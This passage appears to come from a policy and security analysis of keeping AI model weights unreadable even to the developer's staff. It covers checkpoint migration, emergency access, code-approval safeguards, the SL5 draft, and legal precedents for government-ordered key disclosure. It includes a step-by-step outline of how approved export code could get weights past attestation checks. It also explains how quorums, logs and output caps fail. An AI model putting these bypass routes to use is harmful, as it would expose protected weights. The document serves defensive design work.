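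At 10 GB a second, reading the 2 terabytes takes 200 seconds and writing the result takes another 200. The arithmetic takes only a few operations per weight, and the program can process the matrices one at a time, so a single server could finish in well under an hour. If the developer wanted to continue training on the new chips, a full 24-terabyte training checkpoint would take about 40 minutes to read and another 40 to write.

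Converting weights between number formats takes little compute, but the program needs them in unencrypted form. It has to read every weight in a block to find the largest, and rounding an encrypted number would produce nonsense.

If the weights only need to be rearranged for new chips, the developer may not have to decrypt them. If it had originally encrypted each matrix in tiles of 1,024 rows by 256 columns, with a separate tag for each tile, it could give every new chip the four tiles it needs in encrypted form. The model would have about 7.6 million tiles. At 28 bytes of extra data per tile, this would add about 214 MB, or 0.01%, to the model's size. The developer would have to choose the tiles before it knew how the weights would be laid out on future chips, but small tiles would suit many layouts.

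Software that converts weights for a new chip creates another access path, because a malicious version could encrypt its output with a key that the engineer knows. Approving the conversion code is therefore as sensitive as granting access to the weights. The new chip needs new code to run the model anyway, and that code also handles unencrypted weights. The developer can avoid having to approve two programs by storing the weights in a portable format and having the program that loads the model convert them inside the new chip's protected memory.

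The engineers also have to test the result. They can compare the old and new versions on the same texts inside the protected machines and release only a score, but they can't tell from a poor score what went wrong. A full-size stand-in with random weights, like the one for debugging, would catch mistakes in the layout but might miss the effect of small weights that round to zero.

### Migration services and cloned HSMs

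Existing products support some moves to new hardware, but not when the key is sealed to one chip. In that case, the program holding the key has to release it through a handover before the chip fails.

Intel and AMD processors support moving a running protected virtual machine from one server to another. In Intel's design, a small protected virtual machine on each server handles the migration. These two machines check each other's attestation, compare it with a migration policy and agree on temporary keys. The source processor then encrypts the migrating machine's memory with those keys, the host copies the ciphertext, and the destination processor restores it. AMD's latest design also uses a separate protected virtual machine for this, called a migration agent.

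In both designs, the owner of a protected machine can forbid migration when starting the machine. If the owner allows migration, the attestation report identifies the service that manages the move, and whoever writes that service's policy decides where the machine can go. A developer that checks its own software but not the migration service could overlook this access path.

These services suit a move to an identical or similar server. The compiled code has to run unchanged on the new processor, so an Intel machine cannot migrate to an Arm one. The services also move only the memory that the processor encrypts. Most of a running model's weights are in the GPUs' own memory, so the approved software would have to write them back to the processor's memory or to an encrypted checkpoint before the move.

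HSM cloning moves keys but not running programs. According to AWS, two groups of its HSMs can exchange keys only if both came from the same backup, so a developer can't use cloning to send a non-exportable key to an HSM group it set up independently or to another maker's device. AWS also doesn't allow backups to enter or leave GovCloud, its restricted region for US government work, so it partly controls where the keys can go.

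### Vaults that nobody administers

Apple and Signal have both run vaults whose contents they were not supposed to be able to access, and both have had to plan for replacing the vaults.

Apple's vault protects iCloud Keychain, which stores users' passwords. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes clusters of HSMs that guard a recovery record for each user. To retrieve the record on a new device, the user must prove they know a security code without sending it to Apple. Each HSM independently checks that the user hasn't made too many attempts, and a majority must agree before the cluster releases the record. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record.

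The firmware enforces these rules, and Apple says it has destroyed the administrative cards needed to change it. CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016) reported that Apple put the cards through a blender. Any attempt to change the firmware or access the private key makes the cluster delete that key. Affected users then receive a message that their records are gone, and they can enrol again.

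Apple therefore can't repair a flaw in the firmware of an existing cluster. It would presumably have to install a new cluster and let users' devices create new records there. But if someone lost their only device and the old cluster then deleted its key, they would have no copy of their passwords to enrol again with.

CircleID also considered an alternative in which Apple kept the cards, with one copy in the safe of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and another in that of James Comey, then director of the FBI. It doubted that this would solve the problem of government access. Until Apple put the cards through the blender, however, it could still have chosen to keep them, and a government could have tried to make it do so. A developer that wanted a vault like Apple's would therefore have to destroy its own cards before an order arrived.

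Signal, the encrypted messaging service, built Secure Value Recovery (SVR) to let users restore information such as contacts and settings with a PIN. *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (jlund, 2019) presented SVR as part of a system that users wouldn't have to trust with their data. The server runs inside a TEE and limits the number of PIN guesses. The Signal app contains the measurements of the approved server software and refuses to use a server running anything else.

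Signal has replaced the service rather than altering it in place. It archived the first version's code in October 2023, and *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)* directs readers to its successor, SVR2. For a third version, Signal's engineers designed a system that splits each secret across different types of protected hardware at different cloud companies, at a server cost of a quarter of a cent per user per year. In July 2024 Signal added a migration function for this version to the library its apps use.

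The phone already has the secret, so Signal's app can write it to the new service, and the old server never has to trust software written after it started. Signal must run both services during the change and update its apps on every platform. A user who loses their phone before the app has moved the secret may find nothing in the new service after the old one closes.

Both companies could give up control of the vault because each user's device kept a readable copy of the contents. Users can in effect amend the policy by installing a new version of the app, and nobody objects because the secrets are their own. In a no-access design, nobody is supposed to have a readable copy of the weights, so nobody can take the role of the phone's owner.

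The running model could take over part of that role by writing a new checkpoint under a key held in a new vault, as it could after a disaster that destroyed the old keys. The developer would then not have to amend the old vault, which could keep its frozen policy until its hardware wore out. The running software would still need a rule for recognising a genuine new vault. If a retired model had no running copy, the developer would first have to start it on its old hardware, while some of that hardware still worked.

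### A delivery to Los Alamos

Developers sometimes move weights to hardware that belongs to someone else. According to Vox, company representatives and armed guards arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. They had come to install the model on Venado, a supercomputer not connected to the wider internet.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network. OpenAI also confirms that it deployed its reasoning models there for the US nuclear weapons laboratories to use. Neither mentions the briefcases, so that detail rests on Vox's reporting.

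The guards protected the weights against theft on the road. Encryption would have protected them too if the data key had travelled separately, but the published accounts don't describe how OpenAI handled the key. After installation, the weights' safety depended on Venado and the people who run it. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a GPU with an Arm-based processor, so Intel's protected virtual machines would not work there. Unless OpenAI and the laboratory used some other form of protected memory, the government laboratory's administrators could probably read the weights.

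OpenAI delivered o3 under a partnership, and Vox does not report that the government ordered it to. A no-access design would have allowed the delivery only if its policy already accepted Venado, a supercomputer in a government building. Under a strict policy, OpenAI would have lost the project, so developers have a commercial reason to keep the power to amend their rules. The laboratory planned to open two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026. If o3 or a successor moves to one of them, its weights will be transferred again, between machines run by government contractors.

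## Emergency access and the approval of new code

Software can do most of the work described so far, such as restarting a run, passing a key from one protected machine to an identical one, and identifying the server that corrupted a weight. But people must still be able to step in when the automation breaks, and they must decide which new software may run on the weights. Either power can be enough to give someone access to the weights.

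### An emergency request, step by step

Suppose a chip manufacturer publishes a faulty list of revoked certificates, and a developer's key service starts rejecting every machine in the training cluster. The run continues until the next GPU fails. Its replacement can't get a key, so 16,384 GPUs sit idle, which costs about $145,000 an hour at the cloud prices used for Llama 3. The on-call engineer knows that temporarily editing the key service's policy would fix the problem, but her normal account doesn't let her do it.

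Break-glass access exists for such nights. Most of the examples in AWS's *Break glass access* are failures of the login system, and one is a disaster in which a company loses its entire cloud team. A careful procedure would go like this:

1. The engineer submits a request that names one system and one operation, here an edit to the policy.
2. She gives a reason, usually the number of an incident report that other people can look up.
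3. A quorum approves the request, say two of the eight people on an emergency list. They log in by a route that doesn't depend on the system that has failed.
4. The access system issues a credential that works for one hour and only for the policy editor.
5. A recorder copies every command and its output to storage that she can't change.
6. The credential expires. If she needs longer, she has to ask again.
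7. Within a few days, somebody who took no part reads the record, checks that she has undone her edit, and asks why the ordinary tools weren't enough.

The time limit in step 4 is standard advice. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary credentials over long-lived ones and warns against responding to incidents with the root account, which has full access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an internal OpenAI tool that grants researchers temporary access, and a rule that several people must approve access to unreleased weights.

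A time limit works well for access to a running system, because the engineer loses that access when the credential expires. It does much less to protect secrets, because if she could see a data key during her hour, she could write it down on paper as 64 characters. The company can't replace leaked weights as it would a leaked password, and encrypting the files again doesn't help if somebody has kept a copy of the old encrypted files.

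Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes an emergency procedure for running code without the usual checks. Borg starts programs on Google's servers. Before it gives a program the credentials to reach sensitive data, it normally checks that at least one engineer other than the author approved the code in review and that Google's own build system compiled it. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that skips this check. The developer has to submit a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Another process checks programs at least once a day and reports any that started under the flag.

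Google describes no quorum or time limit for the flag. The justification, the record and the notification discourage misuse, but they don't delay the program. Google explains that its first priority in an outage is to restore the service. Letting a program run before anyone reviews it is dangerous for model weights, because a program that reads 10 GB a second can copy a 2-terabyte model in 200 seconds. The security team could open the notification within five minutes and still be too late to stop the copying. A key service that protects weights therefore can't safely have such a flag, even though an ordinary service may need one.

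### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had two large outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December a 25-minute failure affected 28% of the applications that depend on it. Both times, a faulty configuration change reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the repairs took too long, partly because the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems had also gone down with the network. Customers faced the same kind of circular dependency. To log in and change their settings, they had to pass a test that tells people from bots. Cloudflare ran that test on the failing network, so anyone who wasn't already logged in was locked out.

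Cloudflare doesn't say how much time the access problems added, and they weren't the only cause of delay. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reports that engineers took two and a half hours to find the cause of the November outage. The company's status page had failed at the same time for an unrelated reason, which made them suspect a coordinated attack. The newsletter's figure exceeds Cloudflare's for the whole outage, so the two are probably measured from different starting times. Perfect emergency access would have shortened the repair but not the search for the cause.

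Cloudflare said in May 2026 that access had been so slow because it protects its infrastructure with its own products, so a network failure can also block staff from reaching its repair tools. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave access to few of the tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people.

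This lesson is awkward for a developer that worries about government orders. A security team would recommend giving narrow emergency powers to only a few people, but that arrangement made a bad outage worse. The natural response is to give more people emergency access, and to more systems. If any of those systems can change who may decrypt a checkpoint, this also creates an access path to the weights.

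Cloudflare's other fixes set a better example. Most of its configuration changes now go out in stages, and software monitors them and automatically reverts bad ones. If a service receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last one that worked. The company says that if these rules had been in place in November, the fault would have reached only a small percentage of traffic.

A developer could apply the same principle to its emergency powers and limit them to choosing among options that people approved earlier. An engineer could stop the job, remove a machine, switch to a standby key service or return to the previous version of the software. None of these commands reveals the weights, so even a single engineer could have the authority to use them. In the example of the faulty certificate list, the key service would keep using the last list that worked, but only for a limited time, perhaps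 a week. Without that limit, staff under orders could block every new list, and the key service would keep trusting a chip that attackers had broken into.

The emergency route must also not depend on the systems it is meant to repair, as AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* warns. In a training cluster, the service that checks attestation therefore shouldn't run on machines that need its approval to start, and its operators shouldn't keep their login credentials in a vault that only that service can open.

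Returning to an already approved version doesn't resolve every emergency. If researchers publish a flaw in a protected machine's firmware, every version on the approved list may have it, in which case the developer needs new code quickly.

### When emergencies become routine

AWS also lists a more gradual failure, in which people use emergency access for ordinary work because it is easier than the normal change process. If normal approval takes two days and emergency approval takes ten minutes, every engineer with a deadline has a reason to regard a change as an emergency. Even an honest team may use the route first for an outage, then for a fault that could become one, and later for a fix it would rather not wait for.

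The requests show when this has happened. Hardware fails at any hour, and a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week. If 80% of emergency requests arrive during office hours, most of them probably come from the engineers' own plans, though engineers' changes also cause real outages. Other signs are requests that cite no incident report, several requests that cite the same old one, and credentials that people renew repeatedly. A program started under an emergency rule and still running three months later is a particularly clear sign, and Google's daily check would find it. If one team keeps asking for the same access, it probably lacks a tool, and the remedy is to build it.

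Reviews also become less careful over time, because reviewers start to skim when they have many records to check and nearly all turn out to be harmless. ByteDance makes more than 100 manual restarts a day to change code or data. If engineers sent only 2% of those through an emergency route, there would be two to review each day, or about 730 a year. At an hour each, the reviews would take more than a third of one person's working time.

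An emergency route that nobody uses can also fail, because credentials expire and people leave. AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a payments company that tested its route in more than 50 accounts before a large migration, then migrated without locking anyone out. An AI developer also has to practise using its route, but it can do so on a stand-in system with random weights. Drills on the real system would open access to the model's weights several times a year.

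### Why approving code amounts to access

The power to approve code can be as dangerous as a credential, even if the approver never touches a running machine. The key service checks only whether a program's measurement is on the approved list, not what the program will do with the weights. Signing a program that writes out the weights therefore exposes them just as giving out the decryption key would.

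Staff who received an order could carry it out as follows:

1. A programmer copies the software that loads the model and removes the part that computes with it.
2. She adds a few lines that encrypt the weights under a public key whose private half an official holds, and that write the result to storage.
3. The build system compiles the program, and the approvers add its measurement to the list.
4. An operator starts the program on a genuine protected machine, which produces a valid attestation.
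5. The key service finds the measurement on its list and releases the data key.

No check fails at any point. The chip is genuine, the memory is encrypted, debugging is off and the software is approved.

One objection is that an export program takes more people than decryption does. An engineer with permission to decrypt can copy a checkpoint alone in a few minutes. An export program needs a programmer, approvers and an operator, any of whom might refuse or tell somebody, and it leaves a file that proves what they did. The extra people and the file help against a thief and give reluctant staff more chances to resist, but these advantages disappear if everyone obeys.

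A better objection is that a developer could limit what anyone can approve. If the hardware accepted only programs that provably can't export the weights, the approvers' signatures would be much less dangerous. This is hard to achieve because harmless operations can be dangerous in combination. One operation copies a block of numbers and another sends numbers to the user. A model needs both to answer a question, but together they can send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to move towards a solution. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or engineers could fuse a whole sequence into one program and verify it as a unit. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether either method is feasible for training, inference and research on a model's internals.

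Everything a model outputs depends on its weights, so a rule that nothing derived from the weights may leave would also forbid answers, losses and gradient norms. Even a perfect checker can at most limit how much leaves. The safety of approving new code therefore has to come from a limit on output rather than a proof that the code is harmless.

### Safeguards against a rogue and against an order

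Developers already have safeguards for code approval, mostly to stop a single dishonest employee. The table shows how well five of them work against such an employee and against an order.

| Safeguard | One rogue employee | Does it reveal an order? | If all signers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signers | Stops him unless he finds partners | No | Fails |
| Reproducible builds | Stop him from swapping the program after review | Only with a public log | Fail |
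| Public log | Deters him and leaves evidence | Yes, if outsiders can read the code | Fails |
| Enforced delay | Stops him if a colleague notices in time | Gives outsiders time to react | Postpones the export |
| Output cap | Slows him down | No | Holds only if nobody can change the cap, go around it or get at the keys |

Requiring several people to sign new code makes theft much harder. Suppose 20 people may sign and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief. If the system requires one signature, the chance that enough signers are willing is 18%. With two required signatures it falls to 1.7%, and with three to 0.1%. These figures assume that the signers are independent, but a foreign service may recruit friends or colleagues together. The operators of the key that secures the internet's domain name system do most of the key management by hand, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator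 Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that rules requiring several people depend on careful vetting of those people.

When signers are ordered to approve an update, a larger pool makes it less likely that refusals will block it. Suppose each signer independently has a 10% chance of refusing. With 20 signers and a quorum of three, the order fails only if at least 18 refuse, which will practically never happen. With five signers who must all sign, the chance that at least one refuses and blocks the order is 41%, but one lost security token also blocks every update. If the company can appoint new signers, it can replace anyone who refuses. The power to change the list of signers therefore matters at least as much as the number of signatures required.

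Reproducible builds let people check that the program that runs came from the code that reviewers read. Several people compile the same source on separate machines and should get bit-for-bit identical files. If one file's fingerprint differs, somebody has tampered with a build or the process isn't yet fully reproducible. Google's build system, which employees can't easily influence, signs a certificate that lists the source, dependencies, settings and the fingerprint of the result. Google also keeps the source for at least 18 months. Relying on the certificate means trusting Google's build system, whereas an outsider with the source can check a reproducible build by repeating it. Neither safeguard stops someone from ordering an export of the weights, because the build system will compile an export program like any other.

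A public log of approved software makes it harder to approve a program in secret. The log is usually built as a tree of fingerprints. It pairs the programs' fingerprints, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one, the root, is left. Changing or removing an old entry changes the root. To show that a program is in the log, the developer supplies the fingerprints along the path from that program to the root. With 100 new programs a day, the log would have 36,500 entries after a year, and a proof would need 16 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes in all. The key service can check the proof almost instantly and refuse any program without a valid one.

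A developer that ran the log alone could still cheat by showing the key service one log and the public another. To prevent this, the key service can require several outside organisations to sign the log's root. Each of these witnesses confirms only that the new log extends the old one, which a small program can do, and doesn't judge the software. Sui's *Using Nautilus* describes a simpler version for programs in AWS's isolated enclaves. The developer stores the expected measurements in a contract on a public blockchain, where everyone can see the same record. The contract's creator can still update the measurements, and the public can see the change but can't prevent it.

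A fingerprint doesn't show what a program does. Apple publishes the software itself for Private Cloud Compute, but an AI developer is unlikely to publish its training code. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets that a developer has to protect. The developer could instead show the source to a few outside auditors, who would compile it and compare the result with the log. At a company like ByteDance, they would have to read over 100 changes a day, and code that exports the weights can be disguised. A programmer who wants to help the government could write an error message that prints too much, which an auditor could easily mistake for an ordinary bug. The log makes a secret approval public, but someone still has to recognise that the approved code exports the weights.

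An enforced delay gives them time to look. The key service would accept a new measurement only when its entry in the log was, say, seven days old. It would need a clock that staff can't set forward, perhaps using signed times from the outside witnesses. Withdrawing a program should take effect at once, because withdrawal can stop a model from running but can't leak its weights. A rogue employee would then depend on nobody checking the log for a week. The delay would also hold up an order by a week, which helps only if somebody who objects is free to speak.

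If a run can't continue without a fix, a seven-day delay on 16,384 GPUs costs about $24 million. If the fix closes a security hole, the delay gives attackers another week to exploit it. But a rushed fix can also cause harm. In December, Cloudflare's engineers hurried to protect customers from a newly found flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and their change took down part of the network. A developer will want an exception for urgent fixes. But if a quorum can waive the delay, an order can require the quorum to waive it, and the delay then protects only against a rogue who lacks a quorum.

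Approval can also slow research in general. Google exempts the iterative development of machine-learning code from its rules, saying that such code is poorly suited to human review before it runs. It uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security in the environments where it trains and evaluates models had come at great cost and delayed its research.

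The remaining safeguard is the output cap, which applies no matter who signed the program sending the data. At 1 GB a day, one of the limits considered for debugging, sending out a copy of a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 days.

If every signer obeyed, they could try to defeat this cap in several ways. They could raise it, so it has to be part of hardware that no one can reconfigure. They could remove disks, so everything written to disk has to be encrypted under keys that the staff can't get. They could also approve a program that sends out the data keys instead of the weights, since the keys are small enough to fit under any useful cap.

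The cap therefore holds only if the approvers have no power over the part of the system that handles keys. This suggests splitting the system in two. A small core that nobody could ever change would decrypt checkpoints, encrypt new ones and count every byte that leaves. The training code around it would never have access to a key, and the staff could change that code as often as they liked. Whatever training code they approved under an order, the weights would still leave at no more than 1 GB a day. The core would have to stand between the training code and every disk and network cable, which is difficult for software that nobody may repair. It would also tie the model to the hardware that the core supports, as any frozen policy does. The split might be practical for a training run that lasts months, but not for a public service, whose answers alone would exceed the cap.

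### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) is the most detailed public proposal for how an AI developer should control code near its weights. It places every system that needs direct access to the weights in a Weight Enclave, a part of the network with no outside connections. Software may run there only if it is on an approved list and has been tested and signed. The draft prohibits interactive coding in the enclave, so an engineer who wants to look into a failing run would have to write a program, test it and have it signed, even if she needed only one number.

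The enclaves are deliberately small. On the wider SL5 network outside them, researchers may run code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as it stays in confined environments. The same rule applies to AI models that design and carry out their own experiments. This is a reasonable answer to the problem that led Google to make its exception, because most research code never touches the most sensitive weights and so doesn't need the strict procedure.

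The paper requires two people to authorise each operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian, who holds the highest of five clearance levels. Two people with that clearance must also be present in the rooms that house the enclaves. Covering one site around the clock takes 2 × 168 = 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

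The paper lets each developer define which other commands need two people. It advises concentrating on the protected models and their keys, but doesn't say whether signing code counts as an operation on the weights. By the argument above, it should count. A developer that required two people to decrypt a checkpoint but only one to sign a new program would be guarding against the smaller risk.

The draft also uses hardware to cap the data that can leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take too long to be useful even if the other defences failed. It doesn't yet set a number for the cap. Larger transfers may leave on encrypted physical media, which is sensible for moving a model between two of the developer's own sites. But this leaves a gap if staff are ordered to take the weights, because the cap doesn't stop anyone who is allowed to carry an encrypted disk out of the building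 and can get its key.

The draft largely leaves out emergencies. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls. It covers ten of the catalogue's 20 families but not contingency planning, which deals with backups, alternative sites and recovery. It also contains no emergency exception to the ban on interactive coding. These omissions need not be a decision against recovery, since the draft lists availability among its objectives and is explicitly partial. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A complete version will build on a US Defense Department standard for classified cloud systems, which has its own rules for contingency planning. Those rules suit organisations whose staff are allowed to restore their own data, and applying them to weights would introduce recoverable keys.

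The draft is also not a defence against the developer's own government, and isn't presented as one. It is designed to defend against a foreign state that spends up to $1 billion on an operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report that defined the level, proposes a national programme to reach it, so that the US government and American industry can protect the country's AI assets. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough, and suggest that government help may be necessary, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

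That help could make it much harder for a foreign service to recruit the custodians, but could also give the government a say in who the custodians are. If a clearance depended on an official's approval, the government could withdraw it from a custodian who refused to sign, and the company would have to replace him with someone the government had cleared.

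## What a government can order once an access path exists

A government that can send a developer's custodians an order doesn't need to influence who they are. The clearest precedent involves BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. Microsoft holds spare BitLocker keys for much the same reasons that an AI developer would keep a spare key to its weights, and the FBI has used them.

### Recovery keys for three laptops

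BitLocker normally ties a disk to the computer that contains it. A security chip protects the encryption key and releases it only if measurements of the startup software haven't changed. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists events that can prevent the key's release, including a fault in the chip, a new motherboard, a firmware upgrade and moving the disk to another computer. The owner then has to enter a 48-digit recovery key. A developer needs a way back into its weights after the same kinds of events.

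A BitLocker recovery key is a 48-digit number that most people would lose. Windows usually backs it up automatically, either to the owner's Microsoft account or, on a work computer, to the employer's IT department, according to Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key*.

In Guam, the FBI seized three laptops while investigating alleged fraud against a pandemic unemployment programme. BitLocker encrypted their disks, and Microsoft had the recovery keys in its cloud. The FBI served the company with a search warrant, and court records show that Microsoft complied on 10 February 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*. Forbes, which broke the story, called it the first publicly known case of its kind. By the end of January 2026, the government had finished reviewing the three drives and was passing their contents to the defence,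 O'Connor reports in *Guam PUA fraud case*.

Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year. It can't meet many of them because the users never uploaded their keys, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026) that Microsoft helps the FBI about 20 times a year, but Microsoft's figure counts requests, not keys handed over. When Microsoft has no copy of a key, investigators may get nothing. In a 2025 court document, a forensic expert at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, admitted that the agency had no tools to break into devices encrypted with BitLocker.

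Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that people without a warrant could also get spare keys stored in Microsoft's cloud, either by breaking into it or by forging a plausible police request.

According to Microsoft's support page, its support staff can't retrieve or recreate a lost recovery key. That can be true even though another department uses copies stored in the cloud to answer warrants. A developer that says its engineers can't read the weights may be leaving out a similar exception.

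### What carries over to weights

In the Guam case, the FBI could read the BitLocker-encrypted disks without breaking the encryption because Microsoft had a copy of the keys and obeyed a court order. An AI developer that keeps a recoverable key would be in the same position. A developer without one could reply that it has no key to hand over, as Microsoft does when a user never uploaded theirs.

In some ways the developer would be more exposed than Microsoft. The FBI already had the laptops and needed only the keys, but a developer holds both the encrypted checkpoints and the means to decrypt them, so a single order could obtain both. A BitLocker recovery key also opens only one disk, whereas a developer's root key is more like the data recovery agent an employer can set up in BitLocker, which Microsoft describes as a master key for every disk under the employer's policy.

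An American court ordered a company to hand over a key of that sort in 2013, when the FBI wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. The company's owner, Ladar Levison, had to surrender the single private key that protected all of its customers' traffic. He first supplied it as 11 pages of tiny print. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, which he did before closing the service. An AI developer with thousands of employees would probably not shut down in response to such an order.

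The developer has a stronger legal position in one respect, because an American search warrant covers evidence of a crime, contraband, and things used or meant for use in a crime. A suspect's laptop easily falls into these categories, but a model's weights usually wouldn't, although prosecutors might seek a warrant for them if the model had carried out a cyberattack. A government that wanted the weights because they were useful would need some other legal authority.

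### The burden on the company

A company can comply with a warrant for a key it already has with little work. If the government needs more help, it can turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets American courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions.

In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on this law to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones in a gambling investigation. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the FBI could record the numbers without its help. They thought the burden was light, partly because the company already used the same kind of recording device to check bills and detect fraud, and because the FBI would pay for the work.

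A developer whose staff restore checkpoints by hand would be in much the same position as the telephone company. It could hardly argue to a judge that decrypting the weights again would be an unreasonable burden if its engineers had already done so twice that month for its own purposes.

A court may still refuse to order a company to use a tool it already has. In February 2016 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to make Apple extract data from an old iPhone in a drugs case. Apple could do this and, by the government's count, had done it at least 70 times. Orenstein held mainly that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and prosecutors dropped their appeal after somebody gave them the passcode.

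That same month, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses from the iPhone of a dead gunman who had carried out an attack in San Bernardino. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The FBI withdrew its request after an outside company found another way in, so no appeals court decided whether the Act lets a court force a company to write software that defeats its own security.

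Exporting model weights could take much less work than Apple's estimate. An engineer with permission to decrypt could copy a checkpoint in an afternoon. A quorum of five might each spend a day, or one person-week in total. Where nobody can read the weights but staff can approve new code, three people might spend three days writing and testing an export program, or about two person-weeks. A developer in any of these positions would have a weaker argument about effort than Apple had, and would have to rely on the harm a leak could do. A judge might take that harm seriously, or might offer compensation and a promise of secrecy.

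Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the First Amendment prohibits the government from forcing cloud companies to build decryption tools, because code is a form of expression and the order would compel speech. Apple made a similar claim in the San Bernardino case, but no appeals court has ruled on it. Even if courts accepted the argument, it would mostly protect developers that had to write new code, not those that only had to run an existing recovery procedure.

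Congress drew a similar line in 1994. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, telephone companies don't have to decrypt a customer's calls unless they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. The law doesn't apply to AI developers, but it shows that lawmakers have treated a company that holds the key differently from one that doesn't.

A developer at the fourth degree, where the staff can neither read the weights nor run new code on them, would have a simpler defence, because American courts generally don't hold people in contempt for failing to do something they can't do. The defence is much weaker if the developer made itself unable to comply after the order arrived, and destroying a key then could also be a crime. So a developer would have to give up its own access before any order arrives, as part of the normal design.

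### Orders to build a way in

Some governments have laws written to compel access. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order a communications company to maintain the ability to give access to data, and the company may not reveal the order. The press reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to open its users' encrypted cloud backups. Later that month Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users rather than build a way into it. A 2018 Australian law also lets the government order companies to build capabilities, but not ones that would create a systemic weakness. Nobody has publicly tested whether either law covers a chatbot's weights.

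Once a developer has finished a vault with no access path and software that nobody can change, a government order to add a way in would come too late for the weights inside. However, the developer will have to build a successor when the hardware wears out or a faster chip arrives, and a government could order it to include a way in. The current weights would then also be at risk, because they have to move to the successor. If the old vault accepts any new vault that the developer certifies, it would pass its keys to the compromised one, so outsiders would again need the power to refuse a bad design.

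### Key recovery in the 1990s

Governments and companies have argued about spare keys before. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. Few people bought the devices, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the part that gave the government access. From 1997 the government let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in key recovery within two years.

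Officials argued that companies needed spare keys anyway, so giving the government access through those keys would add little burden. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and computer scientists responded by pointing out that companies and the government wanted different things.

A company wants to recover stored files when an employee leaves or forgets a password. It has little reason to recover the key to a conversation, because the speakers can talk again. It can keep the spare keys in its own building and take days to recover a file, and it has no need for secrecy. The government wanted access to conversations as well as files, within two hours at any time of day, and without the user finding out. Abelson and colleagues argued that a system able to do all this would be expensive and complicated,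 and that its store of keys would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies.

Their distinction applies to weights but leads to a different practical conclusion. In 1997, the safe arrangement for an ordinary company was to keep its own spare keys. A developer that keeps a spare copy of its root key has created an access path, because the government would serve the order on the developer itself.

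The developer needs the training run to resume after a failure, which doesn't require any person to read the weights. A government that wants a copy needs them in readable form. A backup that only attested hardware can open, like the one Azure uses between its HSM partitions, lets the developer recover the run without giving the government a readable copy.

### Ninety minutes on a Friday evening

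A government can also issue orders much faster than a court case would allow. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it a directive about the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models.

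The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

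The directive restricted who could access the models, and nobody asked Anthropic to surrender the weights, but the case still shows how a developer is likely to behave under an order. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government's reasoning and complied the same day. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get better results by cooperating than by suing. The assumption that every employee obeys describes this case well, though it may sound extreme.

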